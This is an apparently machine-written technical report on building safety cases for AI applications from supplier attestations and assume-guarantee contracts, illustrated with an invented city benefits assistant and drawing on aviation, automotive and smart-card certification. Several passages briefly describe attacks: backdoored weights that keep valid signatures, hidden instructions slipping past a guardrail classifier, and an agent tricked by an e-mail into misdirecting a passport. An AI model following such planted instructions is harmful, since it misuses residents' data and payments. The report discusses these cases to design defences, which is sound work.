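# Building system-level safety assurance for AI applications from attestations about their components

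## The parts of an AI application and what is attested about each

An AI application is software that uses one or more machine-learning models to do a job for its users. Developers increasingly assemble these applications from parts that other people built. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists the usual parts of a system based on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots: pre-trained weights, adapters, datasets, software packages and container images. Automated pipelines fetch these third-party artifacts and combine them.

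Some of these parts come with a *component attestation*, a signed statement that a named component has a stated property, usually with a reference to the evidence. For example, a model developer might attest to how often its model complied with harmful requests in a test. The *integrator* is the organisation that assembles the components into an application and is responsible for the result. Conscientious suppliers give the integrator signed claims about their components, but the people who depend on the application want to know about the application as a whole.

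### One request, five kinds of component

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A city wants an assistant for the caseworkers who decide whether residents are eligible for public benefits. The city buys or downloads most of the components and puts them together itself, so it is the integrator. Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant whether a household still qualifies for housing support now that one of the adults has found a job.

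The question first goes through a *guardrail classifier*, a separate model or rule set that checks inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can block them. An integrator can place it before the main model, after it, or both. Here it checks the question before the main model receives it and doesn't flag it. The application then searches its *retrieval corpus*, a set of documents whose passages it can add to the model's input. This corpus contains the city's benefit rules and guidance on applying them, and the search returns a few paragraphs on earned income.

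The application sends the question and paragraphs together to the *base model*, a general-purpose language model that another company trained. The city runs this model with an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour without replacing the original ones. The city's adapter makes the model better at the vocabulary and layout of eligibility decisions.

The model first outputs a request to use a *tool*, a function outside the model that the application can run when the model's output calls for it. The application runs the tool, fetches the household's case record and adds it to the model's input. The model then drafts an answer for the caseworker to read. The code that passes this text between the parts is the *scaffold*. It splits tasks, keeps memory, calls tools and feeds results back to the model. Integrators often write the scaffold themselves, and then it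 has no supplier's attestation.

The assistant has four tools. One reads case records, one sends e-mail, one changes the bank details the city uses to pay a resident's benefits, and one approves payments. If the assistant goes wrong, it could produce bad text, as an ordinary chatbot does, but it could also send a resident's benefits to the wrong account.

### What an attestation contains

Software engineers had a format for signed claims before anyone wanted to make such claims about language models. The *Statement layer specification* from in-toto, an open-source framework for verifiable claims about how software was made, defines the core of this format. Three fields hold most of a statement's content.

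The first is the subject, a list of the files to which the claim applies. Each entry contains a digest, a short string that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file of any size. Nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same digest, and changing even one weight in a model of several billion changes the digest. The specification matches subjects purely by digest, so a vendor can rename a file without affecting the match, and including a name is optional.

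The predicate type comes next and identifies the kind of claim, such as a build record or a test result. The predicate is the content of the claim. An envelope containing the signature wraps the whole statement.

SLSA's *Software attestations*, a page from a framework for securing software supply chains, explains how separating these layers differs from just signing the file. A bare signature on a file conveys a single bit, and the signer and verifier have to agree beforehand on what it means, perhaps that this company made the file or that the file is fit for some purpose. An attestation states the meaning explicitly in the predicate, so the signature only has to identify who created the statement.

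Suppose the vendor of the city's classifier wants to attest the share of harmful texts that it fails to catch. The subject is the digest of the classifier's weights. For the predicate, the maintainers of in-toto offer a set of vetted types for common uses, but the most likely candidate, the test-result type, has no dedicated field for an error rate measured on a particular collection of texts. Its fields in the in-toto code library suit a software test suite, covering the configuration, the overall result, a link, and the tests that passed, failed or raised a warning. SLSA recommends inventing a new type when no existing one fits. This lets the vendor attest the error rate, but the integrator then has to interpret each vendor's own type.

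Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a record designed for safety claims about AI components. It has six parts: an identifier for the property, a plain description, the metric, the value, the evidence (the component's digest and a link to the test logs) and the context in which the claim holds. In Zhao's example, an image classifier scores 0.85, a value that can hardly be interpreted without the metric (accuracy under a named attack at a stated strength) and the context (the model architecture, dataset and software version).

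Such conditions have a precedent in ordinary software. *Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity (SCAI)* (2022) describes a compiler that attests that a library is protected against a class of memory attack. The attestation records the compiler setting that enables the protection as the condition for the claim to apply. The next section turns such conditions into contracts, which pair a component's assumptions with its guarantees.

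(The word "attestation" has a second meaning in security, where a chip signs measurements of what a machine is running. The statements here are claims by organisations about components.)

### What the signature proves

A vendor signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for models. The signer lists all the files in a bundle, which may include weights, configuration files and datasets, along with each file's digest, and signs the list. If verification succeeds, the recipient knows that the bundle came from the expected publisher and that nobody has altered it since. Verifying a signed attestation likewise shows who made the claim and which file it is about. An integrator needs to know this first,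 because otherwise a reassuring test result could accompany a file that somebody swapped on the way.

A valid signature on an attestation does not show that its claims are correct or that the signer included every relevant fact. For example, a vendor could run its classifier on five test sets, attest only the best result, and still produce a valid signature. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) acknowledges this limit in the new type of attestation it proposes for the work of coding agents. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) makes the same point about signed build records, in-toto statements and machine-readable inventories of AI components. An integrator can use all of them as inputs, but should not automatically treat any of them as proof of system safety.

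Tan and colleagues point out that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, which is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a rare trigger. Backdoored weights still have a digest, and the publisher's signature on them is still valid.

Public logs of signed statements help somewhat. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an Internet standard for logs to which issuers can add signed statements that nobody can later delete. According to the standard, this transparency does not prevent issuers from being dishonest, but it does hold them accountable. The standard also recognizes that different issuers may register conflicting statements about the same component, and each user of the log decides whom to trust. A signature can remain valid after the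 information it covers has become unreliable, so an integrator that checks only signatures will accept outdated test results.

Even the proof of which file is being used can fail in practice. Many people who run a language model on their own machines use a quantized copy, in which each weight takes up fewer bits (often about 4 instead of 16) so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The developer signs the original weights, but somebody else usually makes the copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular quantized format on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None of the 198 repositories within scope disclosed enough information for an outsider to rebuild the published file bit for bit.

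The zero is partly a result of the file format, which has no field for the build environment that the test required, so every repository was bound to fail on that point. Liu and Tsai took four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, supplied two missing details themselves, and rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. The files were mostly reproducible, but the suppliers hadn't disclosed enough to reproduce them, and an integrator has to work with what suppliers disclose. The maker of the quantized copy can sign it, which shows who made the copy but not whether it is faithful to the original.

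If the city runs a quantized copy of its base model, the digest in the developer's attestation will not match any file on the city's servers, and the attested test results are, strictly speaking, for a different model. If the city instead sends requests to a model on the developer's machines, it has no file to check. According to an individual draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes Internet standards, signing stored model files does not cover the outputs of a model in service.

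### What suppliers attest about each part

The typical safety claim for a base model consists of two rates from a test, the share of harmful requests it complied with and the share of harmless requests it refused. The claim for a guardrail classifier consists of two similar rates.

Claims about adapters tend to concern origin. An adapter is a small, separate file that works only with a base model, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a deployment may combine models, adapters and prompt templates on the fly. An adapter's supplier can readily attest to its training record. The list in Tan and colleagues includes dataset versions, training code, settings such as the learning rate, and the digest of the resulting file. An integrator can use this record to trace the adapter's history, but it does not directly show how the base model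 behaves once the adapter is attached.

A retrieval corpus is a dataset, and *Sentry* (2025) signs and verifies datasets in the same way as models. An attestation for a corpus might cover its accuracy. In Zhao's proof-of-concept case study, which uses illustrative figures, a chatbot's knowledge base of 8,000 documents has an attested factual accuracy of 0.95 against a trusted source.

Less is attested about tools than about any other part. In Tan and colleagues' list, the closest thing to a claim about tools is a statement of the permissions an artifact requires, such as network or file system access. That is useful for configuring a server, but the city could not learn from it whether its payment tool checks that a resident is entitled to the money, or whether anyone can reverse a payment afterwards.

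The city's folder contains two attestations with numbers, both invented for the example. A safeguard's *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that it fails to stop, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. The base model's tendency to refuse harmful requests counts as a safeguard here, so its miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with.

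| Safeguard | Miss rate | False alarm rate | How the supplier tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's refusals | 4% of harmful requests | 2% of harmless requests | In chat |
| Guardrail classifier | 5% of harmful texts | 3% of harmless texts | In English |

Out of 1,000 harmful requests like those in the developer's test, the model would comply with about 40, and it would refuse about 20 out of 1,000 harmless ones. The classifier would let through about 50 of 1,000 harmful texts and block about 30 of 1,000 harmless ones. A later section covers whether the city may multiply the two miss rates to get a figure for the pair.

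The last column matters as much as the numbers because, even if both suppliers reported their results honestly, those results may not hold in the city's application. The developer tested the model in conversation, where the worst outcome was an objectionable reply, but the city will connect it to a tool that approves payments. The classifier's vendor tested on English text, but the city's residents write letters in whatever language they know best.

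### From the folder to a safety case

The city eventually needs a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Zhao describes such arguments as central to safety-critical engineering. The main claim might be that the assistant, with these four tools, is acceptably safe for helping this city's caseworkers decide eligibility. Narrower claims support it, such as that no payment goes out without proper authority, or that the assistant does not disclose one resident's record to another. Each of those rests on still narrower claims or on evidence such as test results, design documents and operating procedures.

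Component attestations are evidence at the bottom of this structure. The integrator writes the reasoning that leads from them to the main claim, and no supplier has signed it. The model's developer has never seen the payment tool, and the classifier's vendor does not know which adapter the city chose. If every signature verifies, every digest matches the file in use and every supplier told the truth, the city's remaining question is what these statements establish about the assistant.

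## Writing each attestation as assumptions and guarantees

The city knows that its base model complied with 4% of harmful requests when the developer tested it in chat. To use the number, the city has to write down that condition and check whether the assistant meets it. Researchers who study cars, aircraft and other products assembled from suppliers' parts use a *contract* for this. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee of how the component behaves when the assumption holds.

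*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) explains why the assumption needs as much care as the guarantee. When work has to go back and forth between a customer and a supplier, the reason is often an incomplete description of the conditions of use, such as one that omits how neighbouring parts fail or which resources they share. A written assumption also settles who is responsible for each condition, so a contract can serve as the technical counterpart of the legal agreement between two companies.

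*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) defines an environment as any component that meets the assumption, and an implementation as any component that delivers the guarantee when it runs in such an environment. An implementation need not deliver the guarantee anywhere else. If the classifier's contract assumes English text, the vendor has kept it even if the classifier misses every harmful letter in Portuguese. To make this explicit, theorists rewrite the guarantee as "the guarantee holds, or the assumption fails". They call this the *saturated form*, and every contract has an equivalent one.

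### Replacing and combining components

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the two main operations for saturated contracts. An integrator can use the first, refinement, to check whether one component can replace another. A new contract refines an old one if its assumption covers every situation the old assumption covered and its guarantee allows no behaviour the old guarantee ruled out. Every component that satisfies the new contract therefore also satisfies the old one.

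Suppose the classifier's vendor releases a version with a 4% miss rate in English and Spanish. The old contract specified a 5% miss rate in English only, so the new contract refines it, and the city can swap in the new version without changing the rest of its argument. If the old contract covered letters longer than 500 words, the contract for a version that works only on letters up to that length would not refine it, even with a 3% miss rate.

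The second operation, composition, produces one contract for two connected components. If the components have contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), the pair has the contract (A, G), where

G = G₁ and G₂

A = (A₁ and A₂) or not (G₁ and G₂)

The first line means that the pair delivers both guarantees. The second can be read as a conditional: if both components keep their contracts, then both assumptions hold. The surroundings have to ensure only this conditional. The second line accepts situations in which a guarantee fails because the components' suppliers, not the surroundings, are responsible for preventing broken contracts.

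The second line is also where one component can satisfy another's assumption. Suppose the city put a translation program in front of the classifier. The translator's assumption is that each letter is in one of twelve languages, and its guarantee is an English version. The classifier's assumption is that the text is in English. Because the translator supplies that English text, the pair's only assumption is that letters arrive in one of the twelve languages. The translator has *discharged* the classifier's assumption, meaning it has made the assumption true.

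The formulas give wrong results if an integrator forgets to saturate. For example, the translator might pass on a letter in a thirteenth language untranslated, and the classifier might then miss it. The classifier's plain guarantee fails, so "not (G₁ and G₂)" is true and the formula accepts a letter it should exclude. In saturated form, the classifier's guarantee counts as kept because its assumption failed, and the letter falls outside the pair's assumption. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives a longer formula that includes this conversion, and *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines the short one in a form that a computer can check.

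### Strong and weak contracts

A supplier that sells to many customers can't know what surroundings its component will end up in. Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of contract in *Tool-Supported Safety-Relevant Component Reuse*. A *strong contract* has an assumption that every customer must meet, so its guarantee always applies. A *weak contract* has an assumption that only some customers meet, and its guarantee applies only to them.

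The case study is a wheel loader, a construction vehicle whose software can move the loading arm to a preset position. The supplier of the positioning component doesn't know whether a given vehicle can travel fast or whether its operator can change the preset, so there are four weak contracts, one for each combination. All four require fault-free operator inputs. When the preset is fixed, the component also needs a working speed sensor on a fast vehicle, but nothing more on a slow one. The vehicle in the study reaches 70 km/h and has a fixed preset, so the software tool keeps the contract for that combination, along with its evidence, and drops the other three.

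An integrator could instead merge all four into one contract of the form "if this assumption holds, so does this guarantee", which places no requirements on the surroundings. But Sljivo and colleagues point out that the merged contract doesn't show which of the original four applies, and the integrator needs to know that to pick the right evidence.

The base model's 4% is part of a weak contract that assumes a chat without tools. The city's assistant has tools, so the city can't use this contract in its argument, even though nobody disputes the developer's measurement.

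### The city's five contracts

Each attestation in the city's folder mentions only one test condition, so the city asks its suppliers which language and input format each component needs, which tools were present, what kind of attacker the supplier had in mind, and how the test worked, including what counted as harmful. The suppliers' answers, which are also invented, give five contracts.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
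|---|---|---|
| Base model | Chat without tools; an attacker who types a harmful request once and gives up after a refusal; "harmful" as the developer's guide defines it | Complies with at most 4% of harmful requests and refuses at most 2% of harmless ones |
| Adapter | None | Comes from the training run and data on record |
| Guardrail classifier | English; plain text of up to 2,000 words; an attacker who doesn't know about the classifier; "harmful" as the vendor's guide defines it | Misses at most 5% of harmful texts and blocks at most 3% of harmless ones |
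| Retrieval corpus | No text from outsiders; no change in the rules since the supplier's check | At least 98% of statements match the published rules |
| Payment tool | The amount arrives as a number; the caller has checked that the payment is due | Pays that amount once, to the account on file |

The adapter's contract concerns only where the file came from, so it has no assumptions to discharge and can't discharge any for the other components. The other four contracts contain ten assumptions, counting the two guides to harm as one, and the city looks for something that makes each of them true.

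| Condition | Assumption | What makes it true | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The classifier receives English | Nothing; residents write in many languages | Open |
| Input format | The classifier receives plain text of up to 2,000 words | The scaffold extracts the text and splits long letters | Discharged |
| Input format | The payment tool receives a number | The scaffold rejects anything else | Discharged |
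| Tools present | The base model has no tools | Nothing; the city connects four | Open |
| Tools present | The payment tool's caller has checked that the payment is due | Nothing; the caller is the model | Open |
| Kind of attacker | The base model's attacker tries once | Nothing; a resident can write as often as they like | Open |
| Kind of attacker | The classifier's attacker doesn't know about it | Nothing; the city publishes its purchases | Open |
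| Kind of attacker | No outsider's text enters the corpus | Only staff accounts can upload documents | Discharged |
| Test protocol | The suppliers' guides to harm cover the city's harms | Nothing; neither guide mentions misdirected payments | Open |
| Test protocol | The rules have not changed since the corpus check | Staff recheck the corpus after every rule change | Discharged |

Six of the ten assumptions are open. The four discharged ones depend on the city's own scaffold, access controls and staff, so the city needs evidence for these as well. No supplier's guarantee in the table discharges another supplier's assumption.

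When an assumption is open, the city can change the application, collect new evidence or restrict the use. For the language assumption, it could add the translator, test the classifier on letters in the languages residents use, or let the assistant process only English letters. The city can't quote the 5% while the assumption is still open.

Even a row marked "discharged" is worth checking again. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) first tried to write a single safety argument for a self-navigating ferry, but it needed too many parts, and responsibilities were spread over companies that did not all want to disclose their details to each other. They then wrote a contract for each component. For each contract, they asked whether the guarantee could fail even though all the assumptions were true. For each link between contracts, they asked whether the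 guarantee on one side could be true while the assumption that relies on it was false.

The link question exposes a gap in the row on the corpus. Even if only staff accounts can upload documents, a caseworker could upload a resident's letter as a worked example, which would put an outsider's text in the corpus. So the city also needs a rule about what staff may upload.

### Recording the dependence in the safety case

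The same structure appears one level up, in the safety case. In *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, Bates, Bate and colleagues divide the argument into modules that different teams can write separately. Each interface lists the claims the module supports and the claims that need support from elsewhere. When another module can provide that support, the developers record the match in a safety case contract. If a component later changes, they can use these contracts to find the affected claims.

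Bates and colleagues try this on an aircraft system that selects and releases missiles and fuel tanks, and they compare two layouts. In the first, each component's module also argues that the component interacts safely with the others, which leads to many cross-references. The second puts all arguments about interactions in a separate module. They prefer the second because the remaining modules then depend less on each other. In the city's case, the suppliers could provide much of the material for the component modules, but only the city could write the interactions module.

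Its main claim would be that there are no hazardous interactions. To support that claim, the city would have to argue that its contracts are complete, and Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, doubt that anyone can establish this. Developers can't reliably list everything their software depends on, and nobody can prove that a formal model includes everything important about the real world. The scaffold, for example, splits long letters into pieces. Every piece is plain text of up to 2,000 words, as the classifier's contract requires, but an instruction that runs across a cut doesn't appear whole in either piece. The vendor always tested the classifier on complete texts and didn't think to list that as an assumption in the contract.

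Suppliers also can't tell which properties will matter for safety, because hazards exist only at the system level. Graydon and Bate describe software that estimates the fuel level in a lorry. The software can't hurt anyone by itself, but a driver who trusts a wrong estimate may run out of fuel, and some large vehicles become uncontrollable without engine power. They conclude that a supplier's safety contract is a guess about what customers might need. An integrator can reuse the supplier's argument when the guarantee meets a real safety requirement of the new system, the stated assumptions hold, and a separate analysis of the system finds nothing else that undermines the evidence.

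That separate analysis is expensive, and skipping it largely defeats the purpose of the contract. The Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 after its builders reused navigation software from Ariane 4, including a function that only the older rocket needed.

Graydon and Bate propose adding two fields to each contract, one for how much confidence the evidence justifies and one for whether the contract might still change. Their sample contract for memory use specifies the exact compiler and processor, and they rate confidence in it as "informative only" because a different compiler could produce a larger program. A customer can use such a figure to choose a component but has to measure again before relying on it. The base model's 4% should have the same label in the city's folder. It is a good reason to prefer this model to one with 15% in the same test.

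### When two components rely on each other

Contracts can also form a circle. Suppose the city's classifier checks both the letters that go into the model and the drafts that come out. The model's developer guarantees that the model never writes in code, provided that the classifier removes hidden instructions from letters. The vendor guarantees that the classifier removes hidden instructions, provided that the model never writes in code. Each component's assumption is the other's guarantee, so both assumptions appear to be discharged.

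There are four cases to consider.

| Classifier removes hidden instructions | Model never writes in code | Have both suppliers kept their contracts? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No, the developer has broken its contract |
| No | Yes | No, the vendor has broken its contract |
| No | No | Yes |

The problem is in the last row, where a hidden instruction gets past the classifier, the model follows it and writes its draft in code, and the classifier can't read the draft. Each supplier can correctly say that its assumption failed. The composition formula handles this case properly. It guarantees that both components work or neither does, and it assumes that at least one works, which the city still has to show some other way.

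Circular reliance is sound if each component relies only on what the other did a moment earlier and something independent shows that the first step is safe. Each later step is then safe because the one before it was. In the ferry, for example, the motion planner relies on the positioning system to move the vessel to each target, and the positioning system relies on the planner to send the targets. The city could also start from an independent guarantee if the vendor showed that the classifier removes hidden instructions from incoming letters whatever the model does. The model could then rely on clean letters, and the check on drafts could rely on readable text.

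A tool can also have a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a program that checks every tool call made by an agent (a model that acts through tools). A call runs only if the agent supplies a valid proof that it respects the agreed limits. In the paper's example, an agent arranging travel may spend at most 2,000 euros and may send a passport only to one consulate. If the agent follows an e-mail telling it to send the passport to a different address, no valid proof exists, so the program blocks the call without having to detect that the e-mail was a trick.

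Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold for any agent, even a malicious one, as long as the proof checker, the surrounding software and the tool descriptions are correct. They make someone responsible for each of these assumptions, and the city's table could use a column for that too. The city could get part of the benefit without proofs. Its payment tool could refuse any payment unless a caseworker had recorded approval of the household and the amount. The tool would then no longer depend on the model to check that a payment is due. The city would depend instead on its caseworkers, who might approve a payment because they believed a wrong draft.

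### Contracts that hold most of the time

So far a guarantee has either held or failed, but attestations about models contain rates. Suppose the city needs the assistant to do five things correctly on a routine enquiry: find the current rule (1%), fetch the right household's record (0.5%), draft the right conclusion (2%), carry the text unaltered from step to step (0.5%), and send the answer to the right address (1%). Each percentage is an upper limit on the share of enquiries where that step fails.

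Out of 1,000 enquiries, the first step fails on at most 10, and the other four on at most 5, 20, 5 and 10. An enquiry goes wrong only if at least one step fails, so at most 10 + 5 + 20 + 5 + 10 = 50 enquiries, or 5%, go wrong. In general, if the guarantees fail with probabilities of at most e₁, e₂ and so on, the whole system fails with a probability of at most their sum.

This bound doesn't require the failures to be independent. If they were, the total would be 4.9%, so the city would gain almost nothing by assuming independence. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 2%. The bound grows with the length of the task. A step that fails 0.5% of the time contributes up to 10% if an agent repeats it twenty times.

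Each rate has to hold on the inputs that the other steps produce. The 2% for drafting can't be relied on if the developer measured it on tidy extracts from the rules but the city's search returns half-relevant paragraphs. If the rate on those paragraphs is 6%, the sum rises to 9%. But the rate only has to hold when the earlier steps have worked, because an enquiry that went wrong earlier has already been counted.

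The sum applies when the application needs every guarantee to hold. Model refusals and the classifier are redundant safeguards against harmful requests, so only one of them has to work. A later section combines their miss rates.

### A three-layer proposal for agents

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) applies such contracts to agents built on language models. Each layer's guarantee satisfies the next layer's assumption. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a care robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00 without disturbing anyone's rest. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules before the robot has observed anything, and it would reject a visit during rest hours. The second uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is certified for the current situation, and it blocks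 the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there. The third supervises the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single safeguard can do all this, because the necessary information arrives at three different times. The point about timing is convincing, since a filter that reads only the plan can't know what is happening in Room 15. But the claim that three layers are *required* is weaker than it sounds, because a single component that performs all three checks in sequence counts as three layers. They also cite a benchmark on which none of sixteen agents reached a safety score above 60%, and acknowledge that this is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it.

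The first two layers suit the city's assistant well. The first would check whether a proposed payment matches the caseworker's request and the city's policy, and the second would check whether the city has tested cases of that type and in that language. The third would need a different design, because the proposal's methods limit speed, force and distance. The city's closest equivalent is a payment tool that does its own checks.

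The proposal gives four formulas for the probability that all three layers hold. The first is the sum bound in terms of success, which adds the three success rates and subtracts 2. The last multiplies the first layer's success rate by the second's rate given that the first succeeded, and then by the third's rate given that both succeeded. It gives the exact probability without assuming the layers are independent, but someone has to measure the conditional rates.

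The second formula is wrong as stated. It is meant to improve on the sum bound by adding back the rate at which each pair of layers fails together. Suppose all three layers fail on the same 3% of tasks, so the system is safe on the other 97%. The sum bound gives 91%, which is correct but cautious. The second formula adds 3% for each of the three pairs and gives 100%, which exceeds the true value and so can't be a lower bound. Adding back only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, in this case exactly 97%.

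The mistake matters because layers that run on the same language model are likely to fail together, as Bensalem and colleagues themselves warn. The plain sum bound is still valid when they do, just too pessimistic.

Estimating the rates is harder than combining them. Each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, so standard statistical guarantees for independent samples don't apply, and Bensalem and colleagues know of no existing method that fully solves this. All the rates must also be measured again whenever the developer updates the model. The numbers in Bensalem and colleagues' example are illustrative.

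They also want a slight violation of a contract's assumption to weaken the guarantee slightly instead of cancelling it. This would require a measure of how far apart two texts are in meaning, and nobody has yet built one that fits these contracts. For now, a letter in English with one paragraph in Portuguese falls outside the classifier's contract, and the city has no attested miss rate for such letters.

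## What other industries require of those who assemble certified parts

Builders of aircraft, cars, payment cards and cloud services also buy parts that come with certificates or audit reports. Each industry has rules for how far a builder can rely on these documents when assessing the finished product. The rules cover what the supplier hands over, what the builder must show, who checks it, and when the builder can no longer rely on the documents.

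### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies complete airplanes and engines, not their components. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) explains that this is because investigators of system failures often find that one component did something unexpected and the others reacted badly, and suppliers rarely describe how their components fail. Looking at a specific aircraft lets the FAA focus on the hazards each component poses there.

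A component's paperwork can still save the integrator work. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which the agency listed as active guidance in 2026, covers software, such as operating systems, that one company writes for several aircraft. It builds on DO-178B, a 1992 standard that sets objectives for developing and testing airborne software. For each objective, the supplier states how much credit it claims (full, partial or none), what it assumes about the component's use, what evidence it has, and what the integrator still has to do. If the integrator has any work left, the credit is only partial, even when the supplier fully specifies that work.

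The supplier also hands over test cases, a list of known unresolved faults, and an analysis of any behaviour that could harm a customer's system. It can withhold its source code from the customer by placing it in escrow, but the FAA must be able to inspect everything, whatever the companies have agreed about trade secrets.

The integrator confirms the assumptions, completes the unfinished objectives, and decides whether the known faults matter in this aircraft. It also measures timing and memory use on the actual computer, which the supplier usually can't do because the results depend on the other software running on it.

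The FAA writes an acceptance letter for the component only after it has certified a product that contains it. Later integrators can use the unchanged component within the letter's limits, and the FAA needn't review its data again unless a new concern arises. But the FAA must emphasise in the letter that acceptance in one project is not approval in another. The letter no longer applies once anyone changes the component. The component can also lose its reusable status if an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition, concerns any system that contains it. The supplier therefore has to keep a list of its customers and exchange problem reports with them.

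Modern aircraft often run several functions on one shared computer, an arrangement called *integrated modular avionics* and covered by the 2005 standard DO-297. *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes how the suppliers and the integrator divide the work. The computer's supplier documents a *usage domain*, an exhaustive list of the conditions under which the computer keeps its guaranteed properties. Each application's supplier shows that its program stays within the domain, and the integrator shows that all the programs together do.

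The aim is *composability*, which means adding an application doesn't invalidate anything the integrator has verified about the others. It depends on partitioning, which stops a program, even a faulty one, from disturbing another. Rushby points out that correct software needs this protection too, because neighbouring software may be faulty and hardware can fail.

The two agencies treat certificates for parts differently. EASA rejects acceptance letters for software because its system does not provide for them. It gives formal credit only for equipment it has authorised, such as a shared computer, and the applicant is still responsible for integrating that equipment properly. The FAA's 2013 guidance on integrated avionics has a chapter on obtaining acceptance letters. The FAA's draft replacement, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, has no such chapter and closely follows the European text.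 Comments on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to ARSA (2026), a trade association for aircraft repair companies.

The draft still relies on the 2005 edition of DO-297. *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* (Matthews and VanderLeest, 2021) notes that this edition predates the use of multicore processors in aircraft. Programs on different cores often share memory, so one can slow another down, and partitioning has to handle interference that its designers didn't originally face.

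### Cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles (second edition, 2018), uses the term *safety element out of context* for a part that a supplier develops without knowing the vehicle it will go into. The supplier makes assumptions about the part's safety requirements and surroundings, and delivers them with its evidence. As Sljivo and colleagues explain, the integrator then checks those assumptions against the real vehicle to see whether it can reuse the part and its evidence.

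Analysis of the wheel loader in the study identified two hazards, unintended arm movement and arm movement while the vehicle is travelling fast. One resulting requirement is that the arm stops within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of its set position. If a supplier had assumed that 0.1 radians was good enough, even flawless evidence that its part met that tolerance would not support this requirement, and someone would have to change the part or the vehicle. An assessor who is independent of the development team, but may work for the same company, reviews the result.

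### A payment card, layer by layer

The smart card industry has the most developed rules for building one certified product on top of another. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, includes a procedure called *composite evaluation* for software that runs on an already certified platform. A licensed laboratory does the technical work, and a certification body, often a government agency, reviews it and issues the certificate.

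Suppose a bank orders a payment card with a certified chip, an operating system from a second company and a payment application from a third. The details are invented, but the steps follow the procedure.

The first laboratory attacks the chip by measuring its power consumption to try to recover secret keys, and by firing a laser at the circuit to make it skip an instruction. The chip's sensors detect most but not all laser pulses, so the manufacturer's guidance is for software developers to make every security decision twice and compare the results. The operating system's developer receives the certificate and this guidance. The laboratory also writes a confidential report for the next laboratory, listing the attacks it tried and the protection it expects from the software.

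The operating system's developer writes a function that checks the cardholder's PIN twice. A second laboratory then makes five checks:

- The security claims for the chip and the operating system are consistent.
- The operating system follows the chip's guidance.
- The right version of the software is on the right version of the chip.
- The combination passes its functional tests.
- The combination withstands attacks.

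The laboratory doesn't repeat the whole chip evaluation. The new certificate covers both layers, and the new guidance tells application developers to use the PIN function and to check any security decisions of their own twice.

The payment application uses the PIN function correctly. But it approves small purchases without contacting the bank as long as the total stays below 50 euros, and it compares the total with the limit only once. When the laboratory checks the application against the guidance, it finds that a well-timed laser pulse could make the chip skip the comparison, letting a thief spend more than 50 euros. Both earlier certificates are still correct, because neither covers unprotected decisions made by an application. The developer adds a second comparison, the laboratory attacks the finished card, and the certification body certifies all three layers together.

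The first laboratory's report also goes out of date, because attackers improve. European certification bodies normally accept such a report for 18 months. If the chip's report is from March 2025, a card evaluation that ends in August 2026 can use it. An evaluation that ends in December 2026 needs a new assessment of the chip, even if nobody has changed it.

The Common Criteria have another route for combining certified products, called *composed assurance packages*, for when the evaluator can't get detailed evidence about the underlying product. The packages come in three levels. Even the highest covers only attackers of "enhanced-basic" ability, two steps below the "high" level normally sought for payment cards. The standard limits the claim because an evaluator with less design information can't look for weaknesses as thoroughly.

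### Cloud services and software packages

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, lets one service *inherit* security controls from another. For example, a company that runs its software in an authorised data centre inherits the centre's physical security, such as its guards. Other controls are shared. The data centre might update the physical servers, for instance, while the company updates its own software. The data centre's operator supplies a table dividing these responsibilities, an independent assessor tests the company's share, and a federal agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. After that, the company reports monthly and is assessed every year. Since 2025, FedRAMP has also been developing a more automated route, called 20x, alongside this established one.

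A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. It lists *complementary user-entity controls*, which the customer must operate for the company's own controls to achieve their purpose. For example, the customer may have to close the accounts of staff who leave. The accountant assumes that customers operate these controls but doesn't check, so a customer can file the report without reading the list. The most common type of report also covers only a past period, often a year or less.

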